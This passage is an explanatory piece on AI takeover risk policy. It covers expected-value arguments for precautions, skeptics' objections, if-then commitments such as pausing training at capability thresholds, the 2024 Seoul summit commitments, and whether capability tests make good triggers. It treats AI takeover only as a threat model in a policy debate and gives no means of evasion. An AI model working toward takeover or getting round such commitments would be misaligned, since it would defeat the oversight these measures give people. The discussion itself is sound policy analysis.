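If a takeover would do 1,000 times as much harm as a precaution against it, and the precaution removes a tenth of the risk, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of a takeover is above 1 percent. Proponents can use this to argue that they don't need to prove a takeover likely. Skeptics can answer that a large enough loss would justify almost any precaution, and that slowing AI down also does harm, such as delaying new medicines. They can also doubt that anyone knows how much of the risk a precaution would remove.

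If-then commitments avoid some of this argument. An AI company promises to take a step, such as pausing training until better safeguards are ready, if its systems pass a capability threshold. Open Philanthropy says this approach is compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, since someone who expects no system to reach the threshold should expect that the company will never have to take the step. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

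These commitments need accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy thinks tests of AI capabilities are not on track to play the role people expect of them. Skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor could also object that capability is the wrong trigger because it doesn't necessarily bring power. A company could answer this objection by adding a second trigger based on what its systems achieve, such as AI-run companies winning 65 of 100 groups.
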